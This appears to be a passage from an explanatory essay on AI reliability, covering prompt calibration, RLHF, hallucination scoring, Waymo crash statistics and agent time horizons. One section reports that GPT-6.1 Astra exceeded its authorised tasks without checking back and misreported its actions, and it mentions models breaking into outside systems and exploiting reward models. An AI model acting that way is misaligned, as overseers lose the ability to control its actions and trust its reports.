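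Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed how fragile these prototypes were. They put four labelled reviews in the prompt and tried them in every possible order. With a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. Swapping the only two examples in another prompt cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

The full model, with 175 billion parameters, was steadier on only some tasks. The table shows average accuracies and standard deviations over five random choices of four examples. The last column includes a correction the team devised.

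| Task | 2.7 billion | 175 billion | 175 billion, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 59.1 ± 10.2% | 93.6 ± 3.3% | 94.3 ± 1.0% |
| News topics | 43.3 ± 8.3% | 61.0 ± 10.9% | 85.9 ± 1.3% |
| Types of question | 25.8 ± 11.5% | 60.2 ± 7.6% | 69.7 ± 1.4% |

Increasing the model's size almost eliminated the variation in results on film reviews, but results on news topics varied as much as before. Adding more examples didn't reliably help either. When the task was to classify questions by type, the full model's average fell from 60.2% with four examples to 45.6% with eight.

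Zhao and colleagues traced the swings to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of it, and words common in its pre-training text. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the smaller model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

The correction measures the bias by replacing the new review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. The correction then divides each label's probability for a real review by that label's probability for "N/A". If a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative", the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative".

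The success of such a simple correction suggests that GPT-3 could often tell the categories apart, but the prompt shifted its answers towards one of them. For one prompt, raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy. However, the method suits tasks with short answers. In longer answers it was used to correct only the first token, which would do little to improve a text such as a letter.

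### Learning from human comparisons

OpenAI changed the model instead of the prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of models with the same design as GPT-3 that were trained further, in three stages, on data from people.

1. Paid labellers wrote good responses to a collection of prompts, and the model learned to imitate these demonstrations.
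2. Labellers compared several of the model's responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences.
3. The model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the model to raise the scores.

The reward model gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For each pair in which labellers preferred response y₁ to response y₂, its loss is

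−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a labeller prefers y₁. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the reward model reversed the two scores, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would push the scores towards the right order. Adding 10 to every score would change neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference. This suits the task, since people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to mark each one consistently.

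In the third stage, a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from the model trained on the demonstrations. Without it, the model could learn to produce odd responses that the reward model scores too highly. DeepSeek later cut this part of its training short to guard against the same kind of exploitation.

Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For requests from OpenAI's customers, a more suitable training objective and some data from people therefore improved responses more than a 130-fold increase in size. OpenAI later used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

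Scale still mattered. Both models had already learned language and many facts from pre-training, and the labellers' demonstrations would have been far too few to teach a network English from scratch. Part of the gap also arose because GPT-3 had not been trained for this job, not because it lacked ability. The comparison measured which answers labellers preferred, and a labeller may well prefer a fluent answer without noticing that it is wrong.

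Wording still matters, even though users no longer need to supply examples. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested about 20 models on several wordings of each question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median model was 93.8% accurate but solved only 77.8% of the problems in all of their wordings. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the figures were 70.6% and 46.1%. The median model solved 64% of the GSM8K problems it had failed in their standard wording when given at least one other wording. Rewording changed answers to individual questions in these tests, whereas a bad prompt could ruin GPT-3's performance on a whole task.

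### Why assistants state falsehoods

The main remaining fault is that assistants make plausible false statements, called hallucinations. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

They argue that pre-training would cause such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't learned. It does learn that a sentence beginning "Her birthday is" usually ends with a date, and it lowers its loss by spreading probability over the possible dates. When it writes text, it picks one of them.

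To estimate how often this happens, they use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E the number of possible wrong answers and N the number of examples. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

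The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, here the mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to statements and how often they occur in the training text. Pre-training tends to make δ small. Suppose 20% of 100 million examples give a birthday that appears only once. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so with δ = 0 the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%.

This bound applies to a model that has only been pre-trained. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" but often doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the usual way of scoring tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. The expected score of a guess is therefore its probability of being right, so even a birthday picked at random, with a 1 in 365 chance, scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular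 tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and one with a 90% chance has 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

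Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly and declines the rest, while another gets the same 70 right and guesses on the other 30, getting three of them right. Ordinary scoring puts the guesser ahead by 73 to 70. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, its 27 mistakes lower its score to −8, while the first model still has 70.

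### Is the scoring to blame?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents a version of the argument. The arithmetic is sound, but whether it explains how real assistants behave is less certain.

One difficulty is that a test score doesn't change a model's parameters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations affect models through developers, who keep the methods and versions that score well. The 2025 paper reports no experiment that trains models under both scoring rules and compares how often they make things up. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, because the scores are used to train the model. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct final answers,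 "I don't know" earned no more for accuracy than a wrong answer, and a lucky guess earned full reward.

Some errors come from a lack of ability and have little to do with guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Better training fixed this without any change in how tests treat "I don't know".

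Search helps in a similar way by supplying facts the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing, but these guesses would matter less because there would be fewer of them.

Test scoring does not seem to fully explain hallucination, because models from different companies face the same tests but hallucinate at very different rates. The website Live in the Future lists results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that separates wrong answers from refusals to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The website is a secondary source, and newer models have since replaced all three. Still, differences this large suggest that developers can teach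 a model to decline more often without changes to the popular tests. Kalai and colleagues would agree that hallucination is avoidable, since they point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and otherwise say "I don't know".

A more theoretical objection concerns the meaning of "false". *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as a statement in the source of the training documents. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, while an error in Wikipedia does not. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem by defining errors separately and assuming that the training text contains none. Real training text does contain errors, which can only make the model less accurate.

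The scoring argument is therefore most convincing for obscure facts, where an assistant answers despite having no relevant information. It explains less about mistakes on questions the assistant could have worked out.

### Easy questions, every time

In November 2026 Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of such questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer all four versions correctly on each of four attempts.

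The best five of the 18 models got 96–98% of single answers right and could solve every family when given four attempts, but under the strict rule they passed an average of only 85.8% of the families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the best model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which passed 92.4%. The lowest-scoring model passed 18.6%, although it could solve nearly all the families at least once.

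A model must give 16 correct answers to pass a family. If its failures were independent and it got 97% of single answers right, it would pass about 61% of families (0.97^16). The leading models did much better than that, so their failures must be concentrated in a minority of families. A person who uses an assistant for the same few tasks every day may therefore see either almost no errors or many.

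Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. A rule that rewards "I don't know" would help with these errors only if the model could detect that it had misread the picture.

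The scores aren't error rates for everyday use, because at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had to get each original question wrong at least once in four attempts. This selection makes the test harder for models than a random set of easy questions. Software engineers deal with this problem by weighting each kind of request by how often users make it, a method called an operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites this method in its case for judging reliability under a particular user's conditions. For example, errors in counting mugs in a photograph matter little to a lawyer who never uploads photographs.

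### A release that OpenAI shelved

Two months before GPT-6.2 Astra topped this test, OpenAI shelved its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short of the company's standard on both counts.

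Although the model was worse in some ways, Jain said it had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. A model that keeps going is more useful but has more chances to overstep. False reports about its own work are especially harmful because people give an assistant long tasks to avoid checking every step. Users can easily look up a fact such as a birthday, but they may have no other record of what the assistant did.

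In 2020, users had to work around GPT-3's unreliability themselves. By 2026, unreliability could lead a developer to cancel a finished model's launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. One such decision doesn't establish a general practice, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes it as a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. It followed a summer in which OpenAI models had broken into outside systems. The article also says that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't judge how far it fell short.

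### What users complain about

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) is the largest study of what users think. In December 2025, a version of the company's assistant, Claude, interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, and Claude then sorted their answers into categories. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. People could raise several concerns, and unreliability was not the main one for many of them.

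Across the whole interview, 37% of people said that AI's unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and about four in five of them had experienced this themselves. By comparison, 22% mentioned better decisions as a benefit. Of the five pairs of benefits and harms that Anthropic compared, this was the only one in which more people mentioned the harm. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability themselves, yet lawyers were also the group most likely to report that AI had improved their decisions. This suggests that an assistant can be worth using before it is reliable, at least for people who can check its work.

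Everyone in the study was an active Claude user who had found the assistant useful enough to keep using, and the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns. When Anthropic later gave Americans a list of 20 possible harms, the most common worry was job loss (64%), followed by dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%). The two studies used different questions and methods, so their percentages can't be compared, but regular users may well worry more about unreliability than the general public does.

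## Self-driving cars: the long interval between demonstration and service

Self-driving cars had to be much more reliable than chat assistants before any company could sell rides in them. A bad driving decision can kill, and a passenger can't check the car's decisions in time, whereas people can often check a chat assistant's answer before acting on it. Reaching that reliability took far longer than the early demonstrations suggested.

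### From desert races to paid rides

A truck from Carnegie Mellon University could drive itself on roads in 1986. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. None finished the 142-mile course, and the best got just over 7 miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a second race. In a third contest, in November 2007, six vehicles finished a course through mock city streets, where they had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars.

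Google started its own self-driving project in 2009 and later turned it into a separate company, Waymo. Andrej Karpathy recalls that one of its cars drove him around Palo Alto faultlessly in about 2014, and that he thought a product was very close. Many people in the industry agreed. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but neither happened.

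Google sent a blind man on a ride alone through Austin in 2015, and Waymo began regular tests with nobody at the wheel near Phoenix in 2017. These tests grew slowly. Waymo drove 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*, compared with 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 alone. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund. The first public service came 13 years after the last DARPA race, and a service opened in the region of Karpathy's ride about eight years after he took it.

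Growth after that was fast. Waymo (2023) counted 700,000 driverless public trips that year. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and over 500,000 a week across 15 markets in 2026. A CNBC report of October 2026, carried in Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), put the fleet at more than 4,000 cars. Most of them are in a few places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists over 1,200 in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles in September, but little more than 50 each in Houston and Orlando.

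Tesla has driven far fewer autonomous miles than Waymo but is expanding. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the company's robotaxis passed 10 million miles in December 2026, though Tesla did not say whether a person supervised some of those miles. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counts 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars, but a registered car may not be carrying passengers.

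Other companies gave up. Uber sold its self-driving division, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business of its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, 14 months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Human drivers set a difficult standard because they have few serious crashes per mile. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was at least as safe.

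Suppose a fleet has r fatal crashes per mile. Its chance of driving m miles without one is (1 − r)^m, just as the chance of completing n steps is p^n when each succeeds with probability p. This is roughly e^(−rm). If r were 3/m, the chance would be e^(−3), or about 5%. So if a fleet has driven m miles without a fatal crash, its rate is below 3/m with 95% confidence. Showing at that confidence level that the rate is below one per 100 million miles requires 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

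Kalra and Paddock used the exact American figure for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 cars had covered 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

This is the easiest case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. After x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to demonstrate a rate that low. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before launching a service.

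Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the national death rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. The company says this is too little driving to compare deaths separately. The miles also come from many versions of its software, and a new version may have faults that the old ones didn't.

The engineering is also mostly about handling rare events. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles. Waymo's fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week by early 2026. At that rate, a situation that an ordinary driver meets once in a lifetime should come up several times a week. A demonstration of a few dozen miles will almost never include one.

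### What a driverless car consists of

Waymo's cars have cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. They compare what these sensors detect with a detailed stored map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. Neural networks related to the image classifiers of the 2010s pick out cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Other networks predict several paths each one might take, with a probability for each path. A planner then chooses the car's own path and speed. Tesla relies on cameras and does not use lidar.

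Newer "end-to-end" systems replace most of these stages with one network that turns sensor data into a path, and Tesla moved to this design in 2024. The whole system can then learn from recordings of human driving, and no stage throws away information that a later one needs. But engineers have more trouble finding the cause of a mistake, and recordings contain few examples of the rarest dangers. Drago Anguelov, who led research at Waymo, said in a 2021 talk that handling cases with almost no examples was still an open problem, which was why Waymo combined learning with rules from human experts.

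Autoware, a freely downloadable driving system, illustrates how much work lies between a prototype and a service. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

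Perception errors don't explain this. In an earlier simulation, *TeraSim* (2025) gave Autoware's planner the true position of every object and state of every traffic light, and the planner still crashed about once every 240 miles. Predicting what other people will do and responding well was evidently a large part of the difficulty.

Simulators let developers expose driving software to events that would take years to encounter on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave, and Waymo was testing its own product.

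All four drivers of progress contributed, but no public experiment separates their effects. Deep learning, an algorithmic advance that itself needed scale, made it possible to recognise objects reliably in camera images. Data was necessary but evidently not sufficient, because Tesla could collect recordings from far more cars than Waymo could, yet opened a driverless service years after Waymo did. Tooling probably made more difference here than in most of the other cases, since maps, simulators and remote support let Waymo run a service before its software could handle every situation alone. Neither company publishes enough about its training to show how much scale helped.

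### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo reports its crashes to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and compares them with police records from the same areas. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own staff, the latest of which, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The company has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles in five areas:

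| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts here follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are approximate because they account for chance in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human rate. The figures include every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

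The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For injuries to pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. The difference is only about half for rear-end crashes, with 169 for human drivers and 88 for Waymo, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The other driver is probably at fault in most of them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS results, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

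Teoh and colleagues provide the best check on Waymo's figures because they work for insurers. They read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

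Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two numbers measure different outcomes, and Waymo also raises its human benchmark because its cars drive more in the parts of a city where crashes are common. That adjustment is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the benefit in San Francisco less certain than its existence.

### Objections to the comparison

Police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, so an error in the correction could not eliminate the reduction.

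Empty cars are a more serious problem, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger aboard. Among fairly severe crashes, someone was injured in 66% of those with human drivers and 28% of those with driverless cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the second figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that its airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good defense of the overall result, though empty cars probably still make the injury figures somewhat too low.

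Jang also found a weakness in the reports, which the operators write. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. A language model given only the written accounts identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in just seven of those crashes.

Some critics object to using the average human driver as the benchmark. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than people is still an unacceptable standard, and the average does include drunk and distracted drivers. A comparison with people in newer, safer cars partly answers this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury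 claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest models.

The results also apply only where Waymo drives. They exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. The cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Crash statistics miss other kinds of harm. During a mass shooting in Austin, for example, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes (The Verge Today, 2026).

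### Recalls and remote staff

Several faults in 2025 and 2026 involved situations that are rare on any one trip but certain to occur in a large fleet. Schools in Austin recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles for a software update in December 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the update had worked, because most of the violations that it knew of happened afterwards. Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

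Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May after an empty car drove into a flooded road (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026). It issued another recall in June because cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

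Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a fault in one is usually present in thousands. Waymo can also send a repair to all of them at once, which isn't possible with human drivers. The school-bus case is worrying because it suggests that a repair may not work in every situation.

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary findings by federal investigators that one of the school-bus violations followed a remote worker's error. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The article also describes a second investigation, into a Waymo car that struck a child who had run out from between waiting cars near a school in Santa Monica.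 The car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, and the child had minor injuries.

Waymo's remote workers answer questions from its cars and can suggest a path, but the company says the car does the driving. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. Without this help, the service would be much less reliable than the crash figures suggest, though a car that can detect when it needs help and stop is already avoiding the worst kind of failure.

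### Does each nine cost the same?

Karpathy thinks Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in five years. If his "march of nines" is right, each nine took roughly two years. Autoware's crash rate is about three nines short of a human driver's, so a team starting at that rate would need five to eight years to catch up at Tesla's pace. That is roughly the time between Karpathy's ride and Waymo's early public services.

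The rough fit is weak support, because no company has published how much work each improvement took, and the number of nines depends on which failures one counts. Waymo's cars complete 99.5% of miles in California without stopping for remote help, which is between two and three nines. They have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is just over six nines.

Public crash counts from different years don't establish how much the software improved either. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found one accident per 42,017 miles in tests between 2014 and 2017. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo had one collision per 167,000 miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is only a fourfold improvement, or 0.6 of a nine, but the early cars had safety drivers who prevented many crashes, so the software must have improved by much more.

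Waymo's improvement since its launch looks less steady. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023. The rate in the latest total is 0.67. The early figure is based on about three crashes, so it can't show that the cars got worse, but there is no sign of a further tenfold improvement. The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% in data through December 2025 to 95% in June 2026, but three serious crashes spread over a growing number of miles would produce exactly that change.

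Waymo seems to have focused on driving in more places at a similar level of safety. If other drivers cause most of the remaining crashes, it may also be nearing a safety limit that better software can't do much about. The public record therefore supports the weaker part of Karpathy's claim, that most of the work comes after a convincing demonstration, but it can't show that each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work.

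### Is the problem solved?

Karpathy said in October 2025 that self-driving was nowhere near done, by which he meant operating at such a scale that people no longer need a licence. He argued that Waymo had few cars because they did not yet pay for themselves, and that the company still needed human drivers but had moved them out of sight. Others pointed out that Waymo had about 2,000 cars that summer, although in 2018 it had announced deals for up to 82,000.

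Since then the fleet has doubled, and the service has spread to more cities with different streets and weather. This is strong evidence that the engineering each new city needs doesn't prevent the approach from expanding. Waymo gave 50% more rides in California in September 2026 than a year earlier.

Waymo's economics remain in doubt. Hubbard reports that its cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second, while the number of rides fell slightly. Requests for remote help rose in line with miles driven, so the cars did not need less help per mile as the fleet grew. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's 4 million miles a week are roughly one mile in 14,000. Its cars are Level 4, which means they can drive without supervision under certain conditions. IIHS notes that Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves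 under all conditions, do not yet exist.

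## Software agents: more ability, uneven consistency

A software agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a program that runs commands. It takes actions, as a self-driving car does, but it can often work on a copy, where a mistake does no harm until somebody accepts the result. By late 2026 the best agents could finish many programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but users still couldn't count on them to finish the same task every time.

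### From completing lines to finishing tasks

In 2021, models such as OpenAI's Codex completed code in a single pass. A programmer typed the first lines of a function, the model wrote the rest, and the programmer ran it to find out whether it worked. An agent runs the code as well. It works inside a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the two repeat this cycle:

1. The harness sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of the work so far.
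2. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a test.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The cycle starts again, unless the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or text.

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that prints the wrong date on invoices. It may find the faulty line, change it, run the tests, discover that one now fails for leap years, and change the line again. A model that writes the whole repair in one pass can't use test results to revise it.

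Developers made models better at this work by training them on tasks with automatic checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check whether a solution is right. Such checks also help after training, because an agent can use a failed test to detect an error and often to locate it.

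Harnesses improved too. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce papers, changing the harness nearly doubled GPT-5.4's score. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses, which he considers likelier causes than larger models, but he offers no measurement.

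The choice between today's popular harnesses matters much less. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks in five harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. Among the 11 models that ran in all five, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness for 0.4%. The first figure is inflated because the models ranged from very weak to very strong, but even among the best five, the model accounted for 65.6% and the harness for 16.5%. A poor harness can evidently ruin a good model's score, but the mature ones are about equally good.

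### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, rates agents by how long people need for the tasks that the agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 for short tasks towards 0 for long ones:

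p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k).

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. At t = H the formula gives ½, so H is the 50% time horizon. A success rate of 80% requires (t/H)^k = ¼, so the 80% horizon is H / 4^(1/k). In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which give k = 0.815.

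The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the 50% horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

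The cause is a shortage of hard tasks. METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It has timed people on five of those 31 and estimated how long the rest would take. When METR re-estimated the models' horizons, GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and chance differences between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. METR (2026) then corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

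In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If an agent solves nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate drops.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks, so the 16-hour warning applies to the older collection of tasks. It also adds open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

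### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents might fail at a constant rate, much as radioactive atoms decay. Every minute of human work in a task would then carry the same small risk λ of a fatal error. This is the p^n rule for repeated steps, with time in place of steps:

p(t) = e^(−λt).

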